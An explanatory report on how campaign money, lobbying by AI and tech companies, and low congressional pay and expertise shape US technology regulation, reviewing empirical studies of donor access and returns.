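# Money in politics, public-sector pay and technical expertise: how they affect government's ability to regulate technology

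## How money reaches lawmakers and where they get technical advice

Legislatures write rules for industries that help pay for election campaigns, employ most of the specialists in their own technology and supply much of the information that lawmakers use when drafting. This could lead to what scholars call regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence causes regulation to serve the industry at the public's expense. That influence is hard to show. A law that an industry likes is weak evidence of capture by itself, because the law may also be good for the public, and a lawmaker may have held industry-friendly views long before any company gave money.

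How exposed a legislature is to outside influence probably depends on its legislative capacity, meaning the staff, money and expertise it has for writing laws and overseeing the executive. In the United States, AI has increased the demands on that capacity while political spending has grown. The 2026 midterm elections were the most expensive in the country's history, and much of the money came from very rich donors and from industries including AI and cryptocurrency (KLCC, *This year's midterms are the most expensive in U.S. history*, 2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen put federal corporate political spending at a record $646 million (*New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections*). That year, legislators in 48 states introduced at least 1,346 bills on AI, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

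### The legal channels

US law treats each route for political money separately. The limits below are those for federal elections in 2025–2026.

| Channel | Limit | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Individual to a candidate | $3,500 per election | Donor's name, above $200 |
| Political action committee (PAC) to a candidate | $5,000 per election for most PACs | Amounts and recipients |
| Company or union to a candidate | Banned | |
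| Anyone to a super PAC | None | Donor's name, which may be that of another organisation |
| Anyone to a non-disclosing nonprofit | None | The group's election advertising, but usually not its donors |
| Lobbying | None | Quarterly totals, issues and lobbyists' names |

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, lists the limits on donations to candidates in *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). A political action committee (PAC) collects donations and gives limited sums directly to candidates. The limits apply separately to primaries and general elections, so over a two-year cycle a PAC can give a candidate $10,000 and an individual can give $7,000. A company may set up a PAC and pay its running costs, but the donations must come from managers, employees or shareholders. Since a 2014 Supreme Court decision, donors may give the maximum to as many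 candidates as they like.

Political parties may give a candidate only $5,000 per election, but they can also buy advertising or polling in consultation with the campaign. The law capped this coordinated spending until the Supreme Court struck the caps down in *NRSC v. FEC* on 30 June 2026. The 2026 caps were $65,300 for most House candidates and up to about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate in the largest state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coordinated Party Expenditures* (2026). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) noted that the ruling left in place the limits on what donors give and the ban on coordination between candidates and outside groups. Under the remaining limits, one person may give a party's national committees as much as $1,063,200 a year, most of it into accounts for conventions, legal costs and headquarters buildings.

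A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Two court decisions in 2010 made these committees possible. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that companies and unions could spend their own funds on independent advertising for or against candidates. Two months later, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government could not limit donations to a committee that made only independent expenditures. The Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) calls the two rulings arguably the most fundamental change to campaign finance law in decades.

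The Supreme Court never reviewed *SpeechNow* (Bangor Daily News, 2025), and campaigners in Maine have tried to take advantage of that. In November 2024, nearly 75 percent of the state's voters approved a $5,000 annual limit on donations to super PACs. A federal court blocked the limit, and Maine appealed, as Palanza (2025) reported in *First Circuit Court of Appeals to Consider Challenge*. The Campaign Legal Center, which is helping to defend the limit, lists the case, *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al.*, as active.

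In practice, super PACs can have little independence from the candidates they back. Petry (2026), writing in *Money in Politics Roundup* for the Brennan Center, which favours stricter rules, reports that both leading Republicans in the 2026 Texas Senate race set up joint committees that divide each donation among several recipients, including super PACs backing the candidate. The FEC allowed this arrangement in 2024. Enforcement is also weak, because the FEC needs four votes for any major enforcement action and lost its quorum in April 2025. By spring 2026 it had two commissioners, according to a notice on the legal news site JD Supra.

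Non-disclosing nonprofits are advocacy organisations, usually registered under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, that may spend on politics without naming their donors. The IRS, the tax agency, lets such a group do some campaign work so long as politics is not its primary activity. The group may lobby without limit, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. These groups also give to super PACs, which then report the nonprofit as the donor, so the original donor can stay hidden. The Campaign Legal Center describes a super PAC that registered in June 2024, quickly spent $7 million against the presidential candidate Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and drew most of its money from one such nonprofit. Petry puts spending by nonprofits and shell companies that hide their donors at $1.9 billion or more in the 2024 federal elections,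 nearly double the 2020 record. In *Citizens United*, the Court also ruled 8–1 that government may make political spenders disclose their donors, but bills to require this have never passed the Senate.

Lobbying, which is paid contact with officials to influence laws or rules, has no spending limit. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a paid representative counts as a lobbyist after more than one contact with a covered official, if lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of their time for that client over any three months. So an engineer who briefs congressional staff a few times a year is not a lobbyist under the Act. Covered officials include members of Congress, their staff and political appointees, but not most senior career civil servants. A lobbying firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter, and a company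 with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

Campaign contributions and lobbying fall under separate rules, but limiting contributions may lead companies to spend more on lobbying. Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (2018), in *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions*, matched the PAC contributions of large US companies to their lobbying. Companies whose PACs hit the contribution limit spent between $549,000 and $1.6 million more on lobbying per election cycle. The researchers attribute this to the limit because they assume that, without it, lobbying would not jump as a PAC's gift to a candidate rises from $9,900 to $10,000. That is plausible, and they found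 no such jump in advertising, research spending or dividends. But companies choose how much to give, and one that gives the maximum may have more at stake in Congress that year and would have lobbied harder anyway.

### Five ways money might affect policy

The crudest possibility is that donors buy votes, giving money on condition that the lawmaker does something in return. A correlation between donations and votes doesn't show this, because it would also appear if donors only backed people who already agreed with them. Better evidence would be a lawmaker who changes position on the donor's issue around the time of the payment, with no other apparent reason, such as a shift in local opinion. If the $10,000 maximum bought votes, we would also expect companies to give it all the time. The PACs that Fremeth and colleagues studied gave the maximum to only 14.4 percent of the candidates they supported,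 and the average gift was $2,267.

A donor may instead be paying for access, which is time with a lawmaker or senior aide. Researchers can test for this without looking at votes, by checking whether donors get meetings that otherwise similar non-donors do not. A meeting may not change what the lawmaker does.

Money can influence votes by changing who holds a seat, without changing any lawmaker's mind. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a nonprofit that works to reduce money's influence in politics, told WYSU that AI spending "really helps shape who is at the table". To distinguish this selection effect from exchange, in which lawmakers change their positions in return for money, researchers have to track the votes cast from each seat as well as each member's votes. If spending works by selection, the votes cast from a seat shift when a new member arrives, while each member's own votes stay roughly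 the same. Researchers often compare narrow winners with narrow losers, treating the outcome of a close election as nearly random. They also need to show that the money moved voters, and sometimes it doesn't move enough of them. In the 2026 Texas Republican runoff, Senator John Cornyn and allied groups massively outspent Ken Paxton, and Cornyn lost.

Fear of future spending is harder to detect, because a threat that works requires no spending and so doesn't appear in campaign-finance filings. A lawmaker might drop a bill after seeing a super PAC spend heavily to defeat a colleague. The independent researcher Molly White told WYSU that the AI super PACs on the winning side would use their victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates". Evidence would have to come from lawmakers whom the money had neither supported nor opposed. If the threat worked, they would sponsor fewer bills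 that the spender dislikes after a well-publicised defeat elsewhere, and the drop would be largest among those in unsafe seats. Large unspent balances are compatible with such a threat, but they could have other explanations. MAGA Inc., a super PAC supporting President Trump, had amassed $342 million by the spring of 2026 and had spent less than $2 million of it on the midterms. Petry calls the purpose of the money unclear.

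The remaining mechanism is the information subsidy, which is research, drafting and analysis that lobbyists give to lawmakers who lack the staff to produce it. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff developed the idea in 2006 to explain why lobbyists spend so much time on lawmakers who already agree with them. On their account, the help lets an ally with too many issues and too few staff do more on the lobbyist's issue than they otherwise could. The effect should therefore show up more in effort (bills, amendments, questions at hearings, passages that match an industry draft) than in votes. It should be largest in offices with the fewest specialists and shrink when an office hires some.

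US campaign finance law covers only the crudest of these mechanisms. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court held in *NRSC v. FEC* that preventing corruption or its appearance is the only legitimate reason for restricting campaign finance. It defined corruption as contributions in exchange for official action and rejected "undue influence" as a ground. On that reading, Congress would struggle to justify a spending cap by citing the access that money wins or the fear it causes.

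### Where lawmakers get expertise

Members of Congress turn first to their personal staff for technical advice. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff, who together cover every subject before Congress and handle constituents' problems. Committees have their own staff, who are usually more specialised and do much of the detailed drafting. Neither group has many technologists. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff on AI, told Transformer that aides keep telling him their boss "wants to do something on AI" but has given no further direction.

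Congressional staff also get help from support agencies. The Congressional Research Service writes briefings, the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills will cost, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes. Since 2019 the GAO has also run a science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. The team took on part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in the 1990s. Executive agencies employ far more technical people than Congress does, but they answer to the president, so they are an awkward source of advice for a legislature that is supposed to check the executive.

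Lawmakers also get technical advice from universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and companies. Fellowship schemes such as TechCongress place technologists in members' offices, though critics complain that some of these schemes have links to the industry. Much of the remaining advice comes from company briefings. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that legislators need somebody to help them "understand what they're not being told". A briefing can be accurate and still leave out an important fact, and a reader without technical training is unlikely to notice.

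Pay affects which technical experts the government can hire. The General Schedule sets salaries for most white-collar federal civil servants. It has 15 grades with ten steps each, a supplement for expensive areas, and a legal ceiling, which was $195,200 in 2025. Pay depends more on the job's grade than on the market rate for the skill, although agencies can get special rates for some occupations. Congress doesn't use this system. Members and committees set their employees' salaries out of a fixed budget, with a cap on any one salary, so hiring an expensive specialist leaves less money for other staff. AI companies pay higher salaries than Congress can offer, plus stock.

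### How low pay could strengthen lobbyists

These facts suggest the hypothesis that low pay reduces expertise in government, which makes what lobbyists supply more valuable. If that is right, a company's influence depends partly on public-sector pay, and raising staff salaries might weaken lobbying without any change to campaign finance law.

The revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the industries or lobbying firms that deal with government, would strengthen the effect. An aide who leaves for better pay takes knowledge out of the office and may later be the one supplying it. An example in the House guidance describes a former chief of staff, now a partner in a law firm, who waits out the one-year restriction on lobbying and then telephones the old boss to ask about the status of a client's bill.

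Each step in the hypothesis could be wrong. People may take public jobs for reasons other than money, in which case higher salaries would mostly go to those who would have come anyway. An understaffed office might rely on the Congressional Research Service or a university instead of a lobbyist. Rival companies may give the same aide conflicting accounts, and the aide can learn from both. The hypothesis also does not explain everything money might do, since a well-staffed lawmaker can still fear a super PAC. Testing it means checking separately whether pay changes who applies and who stays, whether offices with more expertise rely less on industry, and whether that changes the rules they write.

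Money and technical advice may reach lawmakers differently in European parliamentary systems, where the government drafts most legislation and ministries hold much of the expertise. Lobbyists there have more reason to court civil servants, and pay in the ministries probably matters more than pay in parliament. Campaign money is also more restricted. Britain bans paid political advertising on television and radio and limits campaign spending, and France bars companies from giving to parties or candidates. Some European governments have given lawmakers or ministers access to technical staff. For example, Germany kept a parliamentary office for technology assessment, and Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits. Companies can still supply briefing papers, however, and tighter rules on campaign money do little to help officials judge whether those papers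 are right.

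## What campaign contributions buy: a field experiment and studies of company share prices

Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so it is hard to tell what effect their money has. Two months after taking office in 2017, President Trump approved the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which President Obama had halted. The energy sector had given nearly $1 million to Trump's campaign, and many people suspected the approval was a payback. But Trump had backed the industry from the start. The economist Jörg Spenkuch argued in Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) that nobody knows what would have happened without the donations.

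The way donors choose politicians can also hide a real effect. If companies give to wavering lawmakers rather than reliable ones, and win some of them over, the data might show no link between donations and votes, or even a negative one. Kalla and Broockman describe both problems in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). They also cite a 2003 survey by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, who judged more than 75 percent of the research on campaign money to be inconclusive or contradictory.

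### An experiment in 191 congressional offices

Kalla and Broockman varied what lawmakers' offices knew about donors, instead of comparing people who gave with people who didn't. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning organisation with about 3.5 million members that wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO sought meetings with all 191 House members of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, it first recruited about a dozen of its own members who had given to political campaigns. The people asking for meetings were therefore all donors, and the only difference was whether the office knew it.

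The researchers grouped the offices in threes, matching them on ideology, environmental voting record, years in Congress and a few other measures. They picked one office at random from each group and had CREDO email it to request a meeting with "local campaign donors". The other two offices received the same email, except that it said "local constituents". CREDO asked to see the member or, failing that, a senior aide, and did not tell any office whether the donors had given to that member. If an office didn't reply, CREDO sent only one reminder.

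| Most senior person the office offered | Told "constituents" (127 offices) | Told "donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Member or any senior aide | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting of some kind, and chance could easily explain the gap. But offices that knew they were dealing with donors offered a meeting with the member or a senior aide more than three times as often as the others (12 of 64 offices, against 7 of 127). The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was about 0.005, though for meetings with members of Congress alone it was 0.07. Only eight members agreed to a meeting in the whole experiment. Because these counts are small, I would trust the direction of the result much more than the exact multiple.

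Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that they don't know why the offices preferred donors. Staff may have hoped for money, and may also have assumed that donors know more about policy or care more about the bill. In *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers*, a summary for the journal's website, Kalla and Broockman add that some offices may have read the word "donors" as an implicit threat. Every attendee was also a constituent, so the experiment doesn't show how a donor from outside the district would fare. It also covered only one group, one party and one bill.

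The experiment's main limitation is that it measured access, not influence. Nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group, and the House never voted on it. With so few cosponsors, an effect of ordinary size would not have shown up, so this is weak evidence for or against influence.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez (2020), in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, tested whether local governments favour political donors. They sent requests for public records to municipalities in California, Florida, New York, Pennsylvania and Texas, and compared the treatment of donors with that of other engaged citizens. They found no evidence that donors were treated better. Formal requests under a freedom of information law got a first reply sooner, and more municipalities complied with them.

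The two experiments may have produced different results because they asked officials for different things. Municipalities must by law release most records to anyone who asks, and the employees who handle the requests usually don't run for office. Members of Congress have very little spare time, have no duty to meet anyone in particular and need to raise money. Favouritism is more likely where officials have discretion over something scarce, which is truer of meetings than of records.

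### Share prices after close elections

A meeting is worth little to a company unless it leads to something, so several researchers have studied whether donors gain financially rather than whether they gain access. They usually look at share prices. If a lawmaker will do favours for a donor, the company's expected profits rise when that lawmaker wins, and investors should bid up its shares within days.

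Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared listed companies whose candidate barely won an election with those whose candidate barely lost, using races in which a company had given to only one of the two candidates. They summarise the study in a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Larger and more successful companies tend to back winners, so comparing companies across all races would be misleading. Because the result of a very close race is nearly random, the two groups of companies should otherwise be alike.

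The study calculated each company's abnormal return, which is the actual change in its share price minus the change predicted by its usual relationship with the rest of the market. If connections to politicians are valuable, a graph of abnormal returns against the candidate's vote share should jump where the candidate goes from losing to winning. There was no visible jump in the data, which covered nearly 3,000 companies and nearly 19,000 elections for Congress, governorships and state legislatures between 1980 and 2010.

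On average, a favoured candidate's victory raised the share price by 0.05 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect was also indistinguishable from zero in separate analyses of Senate races, races for governor, and larger and smaller companies. Kellogg Insight puts the median company's value at about $1 billion, so 0.05 percent would be about $500,000. The same company gave only $3,750 per election cycle.

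Close races leave out the politicians who might be most useful to a donor. Spenkuch's example is the chair of the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law. The chair is almost certain to be re-elected. The researchers therefore added a second test, using 119 Senate races between 2004 and 2010 and data from InTrade, a betting market that has since closed. Its prices gave each candidate's chance of winning day by day. If that chance rose from 40 to 60 percent, shares in the candidate's corporate donors should have gained about a fifth of the value of a victory. Again, the researchers found no significant relationship between candidates' odds and donors' share prices. This test doesn't require a near-tie, but it depends more heavily on the assumption that prices in both markets reflect news quickly. It also covers only races in which the odds moved, so it still leaves out safe committee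 chairs.

Fowler and colleagues' null result rules out only average gains above 0.3 percent of a company's value from having one more official it supported in office. For a company worth $1 trillion, 0.3 percent is $3 billion, roughly sixty times what OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent on lobbying in 2025 and 300,000 times the $10,000 that a company's PAC may give a candidate over a two-year cycle. For the median company in the data, the limit is $3 million, or 800 times its total giving.

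None of this is evidence that anyone made such gains. The $3 billion is an upper limit on an average, applied to a company far larger than most in the sample, and the best estimate is close to zero. But the study doesn't show that contributions are a bad investment. Fowler and colleagues say that giving could be worthwhile for the company. They doubt that it is worthwhile for any one manager, who donates to the PAC personally and receives a small part of the benefit.

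### What share prices can miss

The close-election design measures the value of having backed the winner rather than the loser, which is different from the value of being a donor. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, offices gave better access to people who had donated to campaigns in general. If companies gain access in the same way, one that backed the loser is still known as a donor, and it can donate to the winner after the election. Both groups of companies would then benefit, and there would be no gap between their share prices.

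It also measures only the value of a single seat. One House member out of 435 rarely decides whether a bill passes, so even a loyal ally might add almost nothing to a company's value. An industry that helps to elect thirty friendly members could still gain a lot. The comparison misses benefits shared by a whole industry. If two rival chipmakers back opposing candidates and the winner relaxes a rule that binds them both, both share prices rise.

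The data also leave out start-ups without listed shares. They cover contributions from corporate PACs and end in 2010, just as super PACs were starting, so we can't learn much from the results about a company that puts $50 million into a super PAC. Share prices also don't measure what a favour costs everyone else, which might be much more than the company gains.

Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda (2004), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Campaign Contributions*, avoided the problem of the single seat by studying rule changes. If contributions bring large returns, news that companies may give more should raise the share prices of heavy donors, and news of a ban should lower them. They used daily share prices for about 450 of the largest US companies from 1970 to 2003. The events they studied included a 1975 ruling that let corporate PACs raise money widely among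 employees, and a 2002 law that banned unlimited "soft money" donations to political parties, which had totaled about $300 million in 2000. Neither the ruling, nor the ban, nor the Supreme Court's decision to uphold the ban had any apparent effect on donors' share prices.

Their own calculation shows how much share prices can reveal. Take a company with $50 billion in revenue and $5 billion in profit that gives $1 million. If it doubles its money, it gains $1 million, or 0.02 percent of its profit, and no investor would notice. If the $1 million instead secures $1 billion in government contracts at a 10 percent margin, the company gains $100 million, or 2 percent of its profit, and investors should react. The lack of a reaction is therefore decent evidence against returns that large, but no evidence against ordinary or even very good ones. Companies may also replace banned donations with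 lobbying, as the study by Fremeth and colleagues suggests, and investors who expected this would have had less reason to sell.

Alexander Fouirnaies and Anthony Fowler also found no sign of a payoff when they studied contributions from the insurance industry.

### Studies that found large returns

*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) used almost the same method as Fowler and colleagues but got a very different result. It studied special elections, which fill seats that members have left early. These elections fall on scattered dates, so a movement in a donor's share price is less likely to have some other cause than on an ordinary election day, when hundreds of races finish together and control of Congress may change.

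Akey compared the share prices of companies that had donated to candidates in 13 special elections decided by five points or less. Shares of companies that backed the winner outperformed those of companies that backed the loser by 1.7 to 6.8 percent of company value, depending on the curve fitted to the data. The gap came mostly from falls among the losers' donors rather than rises among the winners'. Special elections that were not close produced no gap, as one would expect if investors already knew the result. The headline figure in the published study (Akey 2015) was 3 percent.

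That is ten times the largest effect consistent with Fowler and colleagues' results. Noise on general election days can't easily explain the difference, because noise makes an estimate less precise but doesn't usually push it towards zero, and their estimate is precise enough to exclude 3 percent. Special elections may be unusual, for instance because only companies with close ties to a candidate bother to give. But I suspect the main reason is Akey's small sample, which covered 97 companies and only 13 races, one of them for the Senate. Small samples often produce exaggerated effects, and an effect of several percent for one seat is hard to believe.

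Akey also thinks the numbers are too large to be the return on a few thousand dollars, and treats a contribution as a sign of a broader relationship. For every dollar that companies in the sample gave to a sitting member of Congress, they spent $19 on lobbying. The benefits may also be concentrated in certain companies. Akey and Lewellen (2017) found that gaining or losing a connection in a close election had larger effects on companies that are highly sensitive to government policy. An average across 3,000 companies could hide this, because many of them care little about any particular law. Technology companies that expect new regulation probably belong in the sensitive group.

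*Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that donors give candidates more support than recorded donations show. It tracks how candidates fared after the deaths of 278 donors who had been among the 1,000 biggest in a House election cycle between 2008 and 2018. A donor's death is unlikely to depend on a candidate's prospects, which helps separate the effect of losing a donor from the donor's choice of whom to support. Losing a top donor cut a candidate's chance of winning later elections by about 2.8 percentage points, and the effect was larger in close races.

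The size of the donor's direct gifts did not explain this. More prominent donors mattered more, apparently because they brought in other donors and social contacts. Deaths of people who lived in the same state or had similar economic interests but had never given to the candidate made no significant difference.

Lawmakers who lost a top donor also voted more closely with their party and sponsored bills on fewer subjects. While the donor was alive, about half of them sponsored bills with provisions relevant to a company the donor owned, and roughly three-quarters of those lawmakers stopped after the donor died. The last figure is hard to judge without knowing how quickly lawmakers drop subjects anyway. Still, this is one of the few results linking a donor to what a lawmaker does in office that doesn't depend on which lawmakers the donor chose to support.

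The clearest evidence of a payoff to companies comes from Brazil. *The Spoils of Victory* (Boas, Richardson and Hidalgo, 2014) compared candidates who barely won or barely lost seats in the lower house of Congress in 2006. It counted the federal contracts that went to each candidate's corporate donors, a better measure of favours than share prices because a contract goes to a named company. When a candidate from the ruling Workers' Party won, each donor that specialised in public works received an extra $74,000 to $185,000 in contracts, or 14 to 39 times its average contribution. Donors to other parties' candidates gained nothing, even when those parties belonged to the governing coalition.

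Brazil's system made such exchanges easier than the American one does. A company could give up to 2 percent of its annual revenue directly to candidates, and companies supplied 55 percent of the money raised by candidates for the lower house. Most voters had no attachment to a party, so candidates had to pay for their own publicity. Members of Congress could press for spending on particular projects, often when the company that would do the work was already known. Boas and colleagues describe a 1993 scandal in which construction companies had paid members of the budget committee up to 3 percent of a project's value.

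I don't think the Brazilian result contradicts the American ones. The Brazilian figures imply an average contribution of about $5,000, which is also the most an American PAC may give a candidate per election. A gain of $185,000 would be less than 0.02 percent of the value of a $1 billion company, and it is revenue, not profit. Fowler and colleagues could not have detected it. Returns like Brazil's might exist in the United States without noticeably moving share prices, although the Brazilian result doesn't show whether they do.

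### Votes, super PAC money and crypto

Studies of votes have found more signs of influence than studies of share prices, but they do less to rule out the possibility that donors give to legislators who already agree with them. *Vote Buying in the US Congress* (2019) assumes that an interest group buying votes would buy just enough to pass a bill, so bills should narrowly pass more often than they narrowly fail. Two decades of House votes fit this pattern, and the narrow victories coincided with well-timed contributions. Party leaders could produce the same voting pattern by avoiding votes they expect to lose, so the argument depends on the timing of the donations.

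There is less research on super PACs. In *Quid pro quo in independent campaign support by special interest groups?*, Balles, Matter and Stutzer compared outside groups' spending and their positions on more than 1,100 House bills between 2005 and 2018 with how members voted. Members tended to vote with the groups that had spent money to help them, even after accounting for each member's usual voting habits and the views of the district. This rules out the possibility that groups simply support members who always agree with them, but a group could still notice that a member is coming round to its view and spend money to keep that member in office.

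The same doubt applies to the best recent study of a technology vote. The GENIUS Act of 2025 set rules for stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Most House Democrats had opposed crypto-friendly legislation in 2024, but 102 voted for this bill. In *Move Fast and Break Everything*, Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what distinguished these members. The odds of a yes vote rose by 0.2 percent for each additional $1,000 a member had received from crypto interests. At that rate, an additional $100,000 raises the odds by about 22 percent, which would take a member from a 50 percent to a 55 percent chance of voting yes.

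Democrats were also more likely to vote yes if they were more conservative or represented districts with more high-income households or more Hispanic residents. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that the link with Hispanic residents reflects the industry's promise of cheaper money transfers abroad. How the district had voted in the 2024 presidential election made no difference. A crypto company would probably donate to moderate Democrats who were open to its arguments, and these members might have voted yes without the money.

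An earlier study by three of the same researchers comes closer to separating the two explanations. It covered Democrats who had all voted for the Dodd-Frank financial reforms and later had the chance to weaken them. Each additional $100,000 in contributions raised a member's odds of switching sides by 13.9 percent. Donors could still have guessed who was about to switch, but that is harder than identifying members who already agree with them.

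## Lobbying on AI rules and who supplies the evidence

Large companies usually spend much more on lobbying than on candidates, as the companies in Akey's study did. Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg. Amazon spent $17.89 million, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $13.10 million.

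Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying between July and September 2026, the most of any Big Tech company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). It spent almost the same amount, $5.8 million, in the same quarter a year earlier, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Spending by companies that specialise in AI is growing much faster. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 61 percent in a year, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the watchdog group POGO.

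| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

The April to June figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The January to March figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), except Microsoft's, which the advocacy group Tech Oversight published. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. By the summer it had an urgent reason to talk to officials, because the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company in June and its models went offline while it negotiated.

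Lobbying totals for the same company can differ a good deal between sources. Tech Oversight reports $4.1 million for Alphabet in the first quarter of 2026, while Axios reports $2.9 million for Google. One likely cause is double counting, because a company's own report is meant to include what it paid outside lobbying firms, and those firms also report their fees. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* therefore uses the larger figure instead of adding the two. POGO's growth rate implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic at $3.17 million together and Nvidia below Anthropic alone, which would put the total for all three at $5.2 million at most. Growth rates are safer to use than levels here, provided both quarters come from the same source.

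### What the disclosures leave out

A lobbying report gives one total for all the subjects it covers, so outsiders can't tell how much of Meta's spending concerned AI. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's lobbyists also worked on online child safety, privacy and energy infrastructure. Estimates for the whole field have the same problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put lobbying firms' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025, a record, but a contract that mentions AI may be mostly about something else. LegiList put all federal lobbying that year at $5.33 billion.

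Federal lobbying reports list the chamber or agency that lobbyists contacted, but not the person. They omit public relations, grants to think tanks, and the time of engineers who brief officials too rarely to count as lobbyists. Companies report lobbying on state AI laws to the states, under different rules.

A company that lobbies doesn't have to disclose which side it took, and POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight. Some requests are hard to classify even when the details are public. In 2026 AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down AI development together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted to keep rivals out. The companies may have wanted to slow development,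 to keep rivals out, or both. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades, and that a central AI regulator would probably face at least as much pressure from professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine, as from technology companies.

Total lobbying spending is a reasonable measure of how much companies care about Washington, but it doesn't reliably show what they get from it. The number of lobbyists may matter more than the dollars. Issue One found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, about three for every five members of Congress.

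### Why lobbyists spend their time on allies

Lobbyists mostly help their allies, rather than the undecided or mildly opposed lawmakers they would focus on if they were buying votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this help as an information subsidy. In its model, a lawmaker's effort is limited, and a lobbyist can reduce the effort needed to make progress on one issue.

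In the model, an office divides its staff time between issues as a household divides its income between purchases. Suppose the office has B staff hours a month for AI and housing. Each step forward on AI takes p₁ hours and each step on housing takes p₂, so the office can complete any combination of steps x₁ and x₂ for which p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ = B. The lobbyist lowers p₁ by supplying research, draft text and information about which colleagues might support a bill.

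If a lawmaker's office has 40 hours of working time a month, gives half of them to AI, and needs ten hours to write an AI amendment, it writes two amendments a month. If lobbyists' drafts cut the work to five hours per amendment, the same 20 hours produce four, even though the lawmaker's opinions haven't changed. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant because it is useful only to an office that also does some of its own work.

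This explains why lobbyists leave opponents alone. A lawmaker who wants no industry-friendly amendments still wants none when they become cheap to write.

In the example, the lobbyist's draft doubled the number of amendments produced by an office with no AI specialist. If the office had a specialist who could write an amendment in six hours, the draft would still cut that to five, but output would rise by only a fifth. More staff hours without more expertise would reduce the lobbyist's effect less, since each amendment would still take ten hours without the lobbyist. A legislature short of specialists is therefore likely to do more work on subjects that have well-funded lobbyists, and relatively less on the rest, even if every member votes sincerely.

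Anyone can offer this kind of help, including campaigners who want stricter rules, but one side can usually afford much more of it, which tilts the result. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That is an exaggeration, because some companies want regulation, but few charities could hire 324 lobbyists.

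The theory fits AI less well in one respect, because it assumes that lawmakers already know what they want. According to Hammond, some members of Congress want to act on AI but haven't decided how. They have no position for lobbyists to subsidise, and whoever supplies the first draft may also supply their position. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, but think the conditions for it are fairly uncommon. Those conditions may be more common with a new technology.

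### What businesses and others told regulators

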